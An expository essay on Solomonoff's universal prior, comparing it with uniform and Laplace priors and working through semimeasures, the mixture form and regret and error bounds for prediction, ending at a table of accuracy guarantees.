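# Universal priors as a default for predicting an unknown world, and their limits as a guide to strategic choice

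## Predicting and choosing when nothing is known

A universal prior is a probability distribution over streams of observations. It gives some weight to every computer program that could produce such a stream, and usually more weight to shorter programs. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a general method of inductive inference, which is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. Predicting with a universal prior is called Solomonoff induction.

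Defenders of universal priors propose them as the default for predicting a world about which nothing is known. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff used such a prior to solve the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, disagrees, arguing that no prediction method can be both universal and computable and that Solomonoff's approach does not escape this difficulty. The use of universal priors for making choices is also disputed. A probability distribution can guide decisions as well as predictions, but some of the hardest decisions involve other agents who are making their own predictions, and a distribution that forecasts well may be a poor guide to those decisions.

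### Coding a world as a sequence

Suppose an observer records each day's weather as 1 for rain or 0 for dry. After t days the record is a string of t bits, and forecasting tomorrow's weather means giving the probability that the next bit is 1. Richer observations, such as photographs, take more bits each, but the record is still one growing string. Sterkenburg defines a predictor as a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit.

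The dynamics of a world, or how later events depend on earlier ones, appear in this record as the way each symbol depends on the symbols before it. A hypothesis about the world can therefore be a probability distribution over strings. Rathmanner and Hutter give two examples. If someone is tossing a fair coin, heads has probability 0.5 after every history. If someone is turning over a deck of cards in a fixed order, one card has probability 1 at each step and all the others have probability 0, and which card that is depends on the cards already turned over. A theory of physics would also be such a hypothesis if it included starting conditions and an account of which events reach the observer.

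Questions that do not look like forecasts can also be posed as sequence prediction. An observer can classify a new object from labelled examples by writing each known object followed by its label, adding the new object at the end, and predicting the next symbol. Estimating an unknown function from data works the same way, with inputs in place of objects and values in place of labels. The observer can also predict past events they have not yet learned of. Solomonoff claimed at the start of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that almost all problems of induction, if not all, amount to extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols.

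Solomonoff had been thinking along these lines since at least 1956. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he asked the computer scientist John McCarthy how to continue a sequence given its opening segment. McCarthy wondered whether, if we saw a machine print that segment and keep going, we wouldn't accept what it printed next as a reasonable extrapolation. They took the idea no further in that conversation, but it already linked predicting a sequence to asking which machines could have printed it.

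Stating a problem as a sequence does not make it easier to solve, and weather and stock prices are so chaotic that nobody can predict them reliably for more than a few steps. A predictor that gets the next symbol right also may not have identified the process that produced it. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because, in their view, a theory matters to a decision only through its predictions. The observer in this set-up also only watches, so its predictions do not affect what happens, just as a weather forecast does not affect whether it rains.

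### Prior, likelihood and updating

A *prior* is the set of probabilities someone assigns before taking any observation into account. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis gives to what the observer saw. Updating combines the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time.

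With a prior of one half on each bias, the first toss has four possibilities. The probability of having the 0.4 coin and getting heads is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability of having it and getting tails is 0.3. For the 0.6 coin, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. If the coin lands heads, the observer sets both tails possibilities to zero and multiplies the other two by a common factor so that they sum to one, which turns 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.4 and 0.6. The factor is the same for both because heads is true in both, so the observation by itself gives no reason to change their ratio. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one step by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total.

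To predict the next toss, the observer averages the two hypotheses by their current weights, 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. A weighted average of hypotheses, used in this way as a single predictor, is a *mixture*. How much the prior matters depends on how much evidence has come in, as a run of heads illustrates:

| Prior weight on the 0.6 coin | Weight after one head | Weight after ten heads | Probability of an eleventh head |
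|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Observers who start at 0.5 and 0.1 disagree sharply after one toss but hardly at all after ten. The observer who starts at zero never updates, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Much of the appeal of a universal prior is that it reduces this risk. For someone who has no idea what world they are in, the safest way to avoid giving the true hypothesis a weight of zero is to leave out as few hypotheses as possible.

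### The problem of the priors

The best-known case for reasoning with probabilities is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with a person who is 75 per cent sure of a proposition and 30 per cent sure of its negation. If this person bets in line with those figures, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The tickets cost $105 together and return exactly $100 either way. Beliefs that obey the rules of probability, which philosophers call *coherent*, avoid such guaranteed losses. Critics object, for example, that a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet they think favourable, but most Bayesians accept the conclusion, some on other grounds.

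Coherence constrains how beliefs fit together but leaves the starting point open. Suppose an observer has seen one hundred ravens, all black, and is considering two hypotheses. One is that every raven is black, and the other is that the first hundred observed are black and all later ones are white. Both hypotheses give the observations probability one, so updating does not change the ratio between their probabilities. If the observer began by thinking the switch to white ten times likelier, they still think so and expect the next raven to be white, and they have made no error of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes from a raven example of its own that the rules of coherence and updating are too weak to determine whether a run of black ravens should raise or lower one's confidence that the next will be black.

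Sterkenburg describes an establishment view of the problem of the priors among Bayesians, which he traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating on the evidence, but places no constraint on the prior. The prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions, which suit some circumstances, fail in others, and can't be justified in any absolute sense. Its proponents conclude that there is no universal prior.

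Critics usually complain that the subjective view permits too much. Some of its defenders answer with theorems on the merging of opinions, which show that, under certain starting conditions, two coherent observers must be certain that their opinions will converge as their shared evidence grows without limit. But being certain of future agreement is not the same as agreeing, and agreement may take more time than anyone has. Other defenders compare Bayesian reasoning with deductive logic, which tests premises for consistency but leaves the choice of premises to the reasoner. That comparison makes the view easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants to know what to expect of the next raven. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that observations eventually remove the influence of the initial weights, as long as no weight is zero, but add that the weights can matter a good deal over short periods.

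Objective Bayesians want a further rule that keeps bias out of the prior. The traditional candidate is to spread belief evenly over the possibilities, but it is unclear what should count as a possibility. A universal prior is another candidate, and defining it requires some ideas from the theory of computation.

### Programs, universal machines and computable measures

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine simple enough to prove things about. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time before moving to a neighbouring one, and a finite table of rules that determines each move. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. The thesis cannot be proved, because "fixed procedure"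 is an informal notion, but every serious attempt to make it precise has produced the same class of solvable problems.

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run every program. It reads a description of another machine, written as a string of bits, along with that machine's input, and does what that machine would do. An ordinary computer lacks only the unlimited memory needed to be universal. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to write the descriptions, much as there are many programming languages. The choice of universal machine determines how long each program is, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take pages in another.

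Programs can print sequences, and they can also calculate probabilities. A *measure* assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string of bits x, subject to two conditions:

μ(empty string) = 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every string x.

Here x0 is the string x with a 0 added at the end, and x1 is x with a 1 added. The second condition means that the probability of seeing x equals the sum of the probabilities of its two possible continuations. A measure can be used as a predictor by taking μ(x1)/μ(x) as the probability that a 1 follows x. A measure is *computable* if a program can calculate its values to any desired accuracy.

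The simplest example is the uniform measure, which gives every string of length t probability 2 to the power −t, as with tosses of a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, with 1 for heads, the string 110 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. A measure can also describe a world without chance, for example by giving probability 1 to every opening segment of 010101… and 0 to every other string. A computable measure can have an uncomputable outcome. For example, a fair coin tossed for ever will almost certainly yield a sequence that no program could print, even though the probabilities are easy to calculate. The definition excludes cases such as a coin whose bias is a number that no program can approximate to arbitrary accuracy.

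Each program is a finite string, so one could in principle list all programs, and with them all the computable measures. One can then give every computable measure a positive weight while keeping the total at one, for instance by giving the first a weight of one half and halving the weight at each step down the list. Nobody could do this for all measures, because there are too many to list. A universal prior is a mixture that uses such weights to include every computable source of data.

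The restriction to computable sources is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg points out that to treat it as no restriction, one must assume that we only encounter sequences with computable sources. This assumption would be a physical counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis, and he calls it hard to evaluate. Rathmanner and Hutter are more confident. They argue that every model used in science consists of precise rules that one could write as an algorithm, and that even quantum mechanics fits if the machine has a source of random input. But scientists can only use models they can calculate with, so the computability of their models is weaker evidence about nature than it first appears.

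### Three claims about a universal prior

Arguments for universal priors tend to run together three claims, which need different kinds of support.

Given enough observations from a computable measure, a universal prior accurately predicts the observations that follow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, gives a recent statement of this theorem. Anyone who disputes its relevance has to dispute its conditions, such as the computable source or the number of observations.

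The eventual accuracy of a universal prior does not show that it is the opinion a person who knows nothing ought to hold. Suppose a mixture puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on the hypothesis that every bit will be 0 and divides the rest among all the other computable measures. It also predicts well in the long run, whichever computable measure is true, but nobody would call it an expression of ignorance. Anyone who defends a universal prior as the neutral starting point therefore needs a separate argument that it is neutral.

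Even if a universal prior predicts well, it may not be the right distribution to act on, because decisions depend on stakes as well as probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent, where missing a real cancer carries a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.01. Diagnosing cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for not diagnosing it, so the doctor should treat a patient who is probably healthy. An error in a small probability that barely affects forecast accuracy can therefore reverse a decision when the stakes are high enough.

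Acting also changes what one observes. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whether or not today's forecast was good, and can correct a poor prior as the record grows. But a person who is nearly certain that a mushroom is poisonous will leave it alone, and may never learn that it is edible. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the step from prediction to action as short. In their view, combining optimal inductive inference with a theory of optimal decisions should produce optimal intelligence, which is the plan behind AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. However, Hutter and Jan Leike found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent acting on any universal prior explores too little and keeps that prior's bias indefinitely.

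Anyone who recommends acting on a universal prior is relying on its accuracy, its supposed neutrality, or both, so those claims need examining before the question of choice.

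## From indifference between outcomes to indifference between programs

Someone who knows nothing about a world has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, so it seems natural to give them all the same probability. This rule is called the *principle of indifference*, and it works well for small problems. If a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and there is no reason to favour either bias, each should get probability one half. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this the only rational choice.

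The axioms of probability do not include the principle of indifference. *The Principles of Probability* (2025), which builds probability theory on formal logic, treats it as an optional addition, though a natural one if probabilities are meant to measure how strongly evidence supports a statement. The principle also does not specify what counts as a possibility. An observer of a stream of bits could be indifferent between whole sequences, between the possible numbers of ones, between the biases of a coin that might have produced the bits, or between the programs that might have printed them. These choices lead to very different predictions.

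### Equal probability for every sequence

The most direct use of the principle is the uniform measure, which gives each of the 2ⁿ sequences of n bits the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the first 1,000 bits are all 0. The prior probability of that record is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the prior probability of the same record followed by a 1 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the second number divided by the first, which is 1/2. The result is the same after any other record, because exactly half of the sequences that agree with the record continue with a 1. An observer with this prior therefore never learns anything about future bits from past ones. Indifference between sequences amounts to certainty that every bit is an independent toss of a fair coin.

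Rathmanner and Hutter use 1,000 draws with replacement from an urn of black and white balls to show how strong an assumption it is to treat all sequences as equally likely. Only one sequence contains no black balls, but about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ sequences contain exactly 500. Someone who makes this assumption is therefore more than 99.8 per cent sure, before drawing anything, that between 450 and 550 of the draws will be black. Someone else who knows nothing about the urn might instead treat the 1,001 possible numbers of black draws as equally likely. This second person gives a run of 1,000 black balls a probability of 1/1,001, while the first gives it about 10⁻³⁰¹. Both have applied the principle of indifference correctly, but the first applied it to sequences and the second to the number of black draws.

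The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method can learn successfully in every situation. Hutter notes that these theorems, too, assume a uniform distribution over what might happen, and that under this assumption there is nothing to learn.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Spreading probability evenly over the possible numbers of ones, and then evenly over the orders in which those ones could occur, gives a prior that does learn. Under this prior, a particular sequence x with s ones and f zeros, and so n = s + f bits, has probability

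P(x) = s! f! / (n + 1)!

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same formula by treating the bits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and spreading probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Dividing the probability of x followed by a 1 by the probability of x gives the probability that the next bit is 1. This is (s + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's *rule of succession*.

The rule gives probability 1/2 that the next bit is 0 before any observations, and 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999, after 1,000 zeros. As the record grows, the forecast approaches the observed frequency but never reaches 0 or 1.

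Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 times, so the rule put the probability that it would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He immediately warned, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, that this figure suits only someone who knows nothing about what makes the sun rise. Many critics ignored the warning. One objected that by the same reasoning a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance. Laplace would have accepted that the rule is wrong for people who know something about ageing.

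### The zero-prior problem

A more serious difficulty concerns general statements. After n zeros, Laplace's prior gives the following probability that the next k bits are all 0 as well:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

With n = 1,000, this is 0.999 for one more zero, about 0.5 for another thousand and about 0.001 for another million. The value falls towards zero as k grows, so the probability that every later bit is 0 is exactly zero, however many zeros have already been observed.

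This happens because Laplace spread his probability evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. An even spread gives any interval of width 0.01 a probability of 0.01, but it gives any single bias a probability of zero. "Always zero" corresponds to a single bias, that of a coin that never lands on 1, and updating cannot raise a prior of zero. Under the same prior, an observer who has seen a million ravens, all of them black, is certain that not all ravens are black.

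One response, from the philosopher Patrick Maher, is that the number of ravens is finite. If there are N ravens and the first n are black, the probability that all of them are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is above zero. But someone who has seen 1,000 ravens out of a million would still give this a probability of only about 0.001. Hutter objects that this contradicts scientific practice, because people believe that all ravens are black after seeing a tiny fraction of them.

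Another response is to replace "all ravens are black" with "at least 99 per cent of ravens are black". That statement covers an interval of biases, so it starts with a positive probability, and after 1,000 black ravens its probability is 0.99996. This may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next few ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter find it unsatisfactory because people make universal statements, which under this approach must be either certainly false or meaningless.

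The remaining option is to give "always zero" a positive prior. Suppose an observer puts half of the prior on "always zero" and spreads the other half evenly over all biases, as Laplace did. After n zeros, the probability of "always zero" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 0.999 when n is 1,000. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then 1 in 1,002², or about one in a million, compared with 1 in 1,002 under Laplace's rule. If a 1 ever appears, the probability of "always zero" falls to zero and the forecasts return to those of Laplace's rule.

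This works, but it favours one hypothesis that someone picked by hand. A fair coin has bias 1/2 and a fair die shows a six 1/6 of the time, so those values seem to deserve positive priors too. Rathmanner and Hutter add that even an irrational value such as 1/π could be a reasonable hypothesis. Hutter's solution gives a positive weight to every bias that a program can compute. As with the computable measures, one can list these biases and choose weights that sum to one. The prior is then no longer spread evenly over all biases, so the observer needs another rule for setting the weights.

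### Relabelling and regrouping

Another weakness of indifference over a continuous quantity is that the result depends on how one describes the quantity. Suppose one person describes a coin by its chance θ of landing heads, and another by the chance of two heads in a row, θ². Each description determines the other. The first person spreads probability evenly over θ and concludes that θ is below 1/2 with probability 1/2. Since θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4, the second person, who spreads probability evenly over θ², gives the same statement probability 1/4. Hutter makes the point with the square root of θ.

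Relabelling a finite list of possibilities does no harm, because it does not change the number of items. For continuous quantities, the statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same prior under every relabelling. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the rule makes the density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1.

Regrouping is harder to deal with. Suppose an ornithologist switches from recording ravens as black or not black to recording them as black, white or coloured. The extra detail should not affect conclusions about blackness. But if the ornithologist spreads probability evenly over all possible proportions of the categories, the switch lowers the probability that the first raven is black from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that most ravens are black from 1/2 to 1/4. Even after ten black ravens in a row, the probability that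 the next is black is 11/13 (0.85) under the three-way scheme and 11/12 (0.92) under the two-way scheme.

Hutter considers the standard family of priors for such problems, which generalises Laplace's rule to any number of categories. Only one prior in the family treats all the categories alike and gives consistent predictions however they are regrouped. An observer who uses it and sees a single black raven becomes certain that the next will be black. The statistician Peter Walley concluded that no single prior is acceptable here and worked with sets of priors.

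Hutter argues that weights based on programs largely avoid both problems. He gives each bias θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ), the complexity of θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If short programs convert old labels into new ones and back, the shortest programs for an old label and its new counterpart differ at most slightly in length, so their weights differ only by a limited factor. When someone merges several fine descriptions into a coarse one, their weights add up to the weight of the coarse one, again within a limited factor.

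The strength of this guarantee depends on the size of the factor. A conversion program of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Hutter considers even an additive constant of 100 reasonable, and 100 bits correspond to a factor of about 10³⁰. But evidence can overcome such factors fairly quickly. Twenty zeros in a row shift the odds between "always zero" and a fair coin by a factor of about a million. The guarantee helps little when someone has only a few observations, and it covers only conversions that a short program can carry out.

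### Equal probability for programs of equal length

So far the observer has assumed that the bits behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. Solomonoff's setting drops that assumption. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes an observer who knows only that the process generating the bits has a computable probability distribution. The natural possibilities for this observer to consider are programs.

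There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. But there are only finitely many programs of any given length, and Hutter uses this fact to extend the principle of indifference. Suppose some program of at most ten bits prints everything the observer will ever see. The observer gives each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings the same probability. The machine ignores any bits after the end of a program, so a two-bit program can be filled out to ten bits by adding any of the 256 eight-bit strings. It therefore gets 256/1,024 of the probability, or 1/4. A three-bit program gets 1/8 and an eight-bit program gets 1/256.

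These shares would be the same if the limit were a hundred bits or a million, so the observer does not need to know the limit and can let it grow without end. The result is the first form of the universal prior:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p that make the machine print a sequence starting with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop the machine from printing x. This condition prevents the sum from counting the same program again with padding. M(x) is also the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when a fair coin supplies each bit of its input. The machine has to be *monotone*, meaning that it reads its input and writes its output in one direction, without erasing anything. More input can then lengthen the output but never change what the machine has already printed.

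Short programs get more weight because more long strings begin with them, not because the observer was told to prefer them. It is disputed whether this gives any support to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a sequence also gains probability if many different programs print it.

A prior over deterministic programs can include worlds governed by chance. If a three-bit instruction tells the machine to copy the rest of its input to the output, and that input is random, the output is a series of fair coin tosses. Random input starts with those three bits with probability 1/8, so the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/8 in this machine's prior. Other programs convert random input into other random processes. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this with having to open one of two doors,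 when a cat is behind one and a dog behind the other. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that the cat is behind the first door has a probabilistic forecast, even though each possible arrangement is fixed.

### Semimeasures

The probabilities M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more.

A simple machine shows the effect. It prints zeros forever if its input starts with 0, ones forever if it starts with 10, and a single 0 and then nothing more if it starts with 11. With random input, these cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The output starts with 0 in the first and third cases, so the probability of 0 is 3/4. The probability of 00 is 1/2 and the probability of 01 is zero. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the output stops after one 0. An observer who has seen one 0 would give probability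 2/3 to another 0 and probability zero to a 1, with 1/3 left over.

A distribution of this kind is a *semimeasure*. It assigns a number ν(x) of at least zero to every finite string x and satisfies

ν(empty string) ≤ 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x.

A measure is the special case in which both are equalities. No choice of universal machine removes the gap, because for any program that prints x and continues, a somewhat longer program runs the first one and stops as soon as it has printed x (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*). The probabilities of the continuations of any string x therefore add up to less than the probability of x.

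Neth considers this a problem for treating M as a set of rational beliefs, since beliefs that break the rules of probability are open to Dutch books. He describes two remedies. The first, which Solomonoff used, is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. In the simple machine above, an observer who had seen one 0 would then be certain of another. The second is to treat the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg doubts this interpretation. He argues that if a string of bits can describe everything that might happen, it can also describe the end of the sequence, so no probability needs to go missing. In his view, semimeasures are mainly a technical device for making the second definition of the universal prior work.

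### The universal prior as a mixture

The second definition is a mixture over a list of hypotheses. Ideally the list would contain every computable measure and nothing else, but no program can print such a list, because no program can always determine whether another program defines a measure. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) explains how Leonid Levin solved this problem by enlarging the class of hypotheses.

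Levin's class consists of the *semicomputable* semimeasures. A semimeasure is semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards its true value, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. M is semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a new minimal program p has printed x. The total never exceeds M(x), but nobody can be sure how much will still be added, which is one reason the universal prior is not computable.

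A program can list all the semicomputable semimeasures, with some repetitions, and the list includes every computable measure. If ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on are the members of this list, the second form of the universal prior is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

where every weight is positive, the weights add up to at most one, and the weights are themselves semicomputable. The mixture is again a semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears somewhere on its own list.

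Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree to within a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved that they produce exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value each prior gives to the empty string.

The machine definition leads to the mixture because every working program for a universal machine has two parts, a code that identifies one of the monotone machines and the input for that machine. When the universal machine's input is random, the code for machine i turns up with some probability wᵢ, and the universal machine then behaves exactly as machine i would with random input. M(x) is therefore an average, with weights wᵢ, of the probabilities that each monotone machine's output starts with x. Every semicomputable semimeasure describes the random-input behaviour of some monotone machine, so this average is a mixture of the second kind.

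The other direction starts from given weights and builds a machine to match. Suppose a hypothesis has weight 3/8. Because 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, we can give it a two-bit code and a three-bit code, and random input will begin with one of them with probability 3/8. Doing the same for every other hypothesis gives a machine whose output on random input follows the mixture. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, noticed that the published proof did not show that this machine is universal, and explained how to fill the gap.

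The theorem makes choosing a universal machine equivalent to choosing a set of weights. Both forms are also dominant. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), which means the mixture gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given hypothesis gives it. Wood and colleagues show that some dominant semimeasures are not universal priors in either form. For example, one can change a universal prior so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each, with no probability lost at that step. They note that dominance is enough to prove that the predictions become accurate, and they leave open whether universal priors have any further advantage.

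### A small mixture at work

A universal prior has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose a machine has a two-bit program for "all zeros", a three-bit program for "fair coin" and an eight-bit program for "ten zeros, then ones for ever". Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/256. Leaving out the other hypotheses changes the numbers but not the method.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of ten zeros | Product | Share after ten zeros |
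|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1/4 | 1 | 2,048/8,192 | 0.984 |
| Fair coin | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 1/8,192 | 0.0005 |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 1/256 | 1 | 32/8,192 | 0.015 |

The three products add up to 2,081/8,192, and each hypothesis's probability is its product divided by that total. The next bit is certain to be 1 if the third hypothesis is true, and has a one-half chance of being 1 if the coin is fair. The probability of a 1 is therefore (32 + 0.5)/2,081, or about 0.016.

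The data have nearly eliminated the fair coin, but they don't separate the other two hypotheses, which both predicted ten zeros with certainty. "All zeros" is still 64 times as probable as "ten zeros, then ones" because its program is six bits shorter. As in the raven problem, coherence alone allows any ratio between the two hypotheses, and here the program lengths determine it.

If the next observation is a 0, it rules out the third hypothesis, and the probability that the following bit is 1 falls to about 0.0001. If it is a 1, it rules out "all zeros", and the probability that the following bit is also 1 rises to 0.99.

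The three ways of being indifferent can now be compared on the same data:

| Zeros seen so far | Next bit is 1: all sequences equal | Next bit is 1: Laplace's rule | Next bit is 1: small mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

Under the small mixture, the probability of a 1 jumps at the eleventh bit and then falls again, because one hypothesis predicts a change there. A full universal prior contains such a hypothesis for every possible turning point. Hutter shows that after n zeros it gives a 1 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of n. Because 2²⁰ is a simple number, an observer who used this prior would worry more about day 2²⁰ than about a typical day with a number of similar size. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but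 compares it with the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. He also shows that the probabilities of a 1 over an endless run of zeros have a finite sum, so large jumps must be rare.

### Indifference between programs as a choice of partition

Solomonoff justified the machine form by calling the input the "cause" of the output and treating all inputs of the same length as equally probable, since there is no reason in advance to prefer one to another. People can give the same reason for treating all sequences as equally probable. The two approaches divide the possibilities differently, and the principle of indifference does not determine which division to use.

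Indifference between outcomes and indifference between programs can conflict even over a single bit. An observer who knows nothing might expect the first bit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A universal prior may instead assign more probability to 0 if "all zeros" has a shorter program than "all ones" on the machine that defines the prior, and more to 1 if the reverse is true.

*The Principles of Probability* gives a precise version of the principle of indifference, on which two statements must have the same probability if they differ only by a swap of names that leaves the evidence unchanged. This applies to a coin whose two faces differ only in their labels, but not to two programs of equal length if we know how the machine works. The machine does different things with the two programs, so swapping their names would make what we know about it false. Giving programs equal probability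 therefore needs some other justification.

Sterkenburg raises a further objection about the fair coin that supplies the input. Suppose the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.6. The input 111 then has probability 0.216 and the input 000 has probability 0.064, so programs of equal length are no longer equally probable. Yet the resulting distribution over outputs is still a universal prior, because some other universal machine would produce it from a fair coin. Sterkenburg proves that this holds for any computable source of input that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, as long as each of the machine's codes has a positive probability. He also proves the converse, that every universal prior is the output distribution of some universal machine fed by such a source. He concludes that the fair coin is only one of many ways to describe these priors, and that an argument for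 them that depends on it is weak.

A defender can correctly reply that this changes the machine along with the coin. On a fixed machine, a fair coin and a biased coin give different priors, and only the fair coin treats programs of equal length alike. But the case for neutrality then depends on the choice of machine, which the principle of indifference does not settle.

A better reply is that universal priors disagree much less than the older kinds of indifference do. A person who is indifferent between numbers of ones learns from the data, but a person who is indifferent between sequences never does. Any two universal priors stay within a constant factor of each other on every sequence, and both give "always zero" a positive probability. This is an advantage over Laplace's prior, but it comes from giving every computable hypothesis positive weight, so a mixture with 99.9 per cent of its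 weight on "all zeros" has it too. By the equivalence theorem, such a mixture is also the output distribution of some universal machine fed with fair coin flips, so a person who adopted it could also claim to be indifferent between programs.

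## The main argument: bounded error in every computable world

The main argument for predicting with a universal prior concerns an observer who only watches a sequence. It assumes that the sequence comes from some unknown computable measure, but it does not require the prior to be neutral. Because a universal prior gives every computable measure a positive weight, its total loss can never exceed that of the true measure by more than a fixed amount, however long the sequence runs. Any excess loss per prediction therefore shrinks toward zero on average, and in the long run the observer predicts about as well as someone who knew the true measure from the start.

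### Dominance limits the total loss

*Logarithmic loss* is one way to score predictors so they can be compared. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came next loses −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2 and ten bits if p was 1/1,024.

If we multiply together the probabilities that a predictor gave to each symbol of a record x, we get the probability it gave to x as a whole. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability of x. Now let ξ be a mixture and let ν be one of its hypotheses, with weight w. The *regret* of ξ relative to ν is how much more ξ has lost in total:

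regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ ν(x) = log₂ (ν(x)/ξ(x))

By dominance, ξ(x) is at least wν(x), so the ratio ν(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w. Therefore

regret ≤ −log₂ w

As Sterkenburg emphasises, this holds on every sequence. The proof uses no averaging, and it makes no assumption about what produced x.

Suppose the law of some world has a 100-bit program, and so a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who predicts with the mixture will lose at most 100 bits more than someone who knows the law, however long they both predict. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. But even someone who knows the law may not predict well. If the law is that of a fair coin, they lose one bit on every toss.

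### From lost bits to accurate probabilities

An observer may also want to know how far the forecast probabilities are from the true ones. Solomonoff proved a bound on this in 1978. Let μ be the measure that generates the sequence, let w be its weight, and let eₜ be the difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to a 1 at step t. Averaged over the sequences that μ might produce,

expected value of (e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …) ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

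where ln is the natural logarithm. For a law with a K-bit program, the right-hand side is ½ K ln 2, or about 0.35K.

The proof starts from the regret bound, with losses now measured in natural logarithms. If the forecast at some step is off by e, the expected extra loss at that step is at least 2e². For example, if a 1 is certain and the mixture gives it probability 1/2, the extra loss is ln 2, or 0.69, while 2e² is 0.5. The expected extra losses add up to at most ln(1/w), so the expected squared errors add up to at most half of that. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), gives a bound of ln(1/w) because he adds the squared errors for both symbols, which doubles the total since the errors on 0 and 1 are equally large in a binary sequence.

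For a law with a 100-bit program, the two bounds give the following guarantees:

| Predictions made | Average extra loss is at most | Root-mean-square error in probability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 bits | 0.006 |

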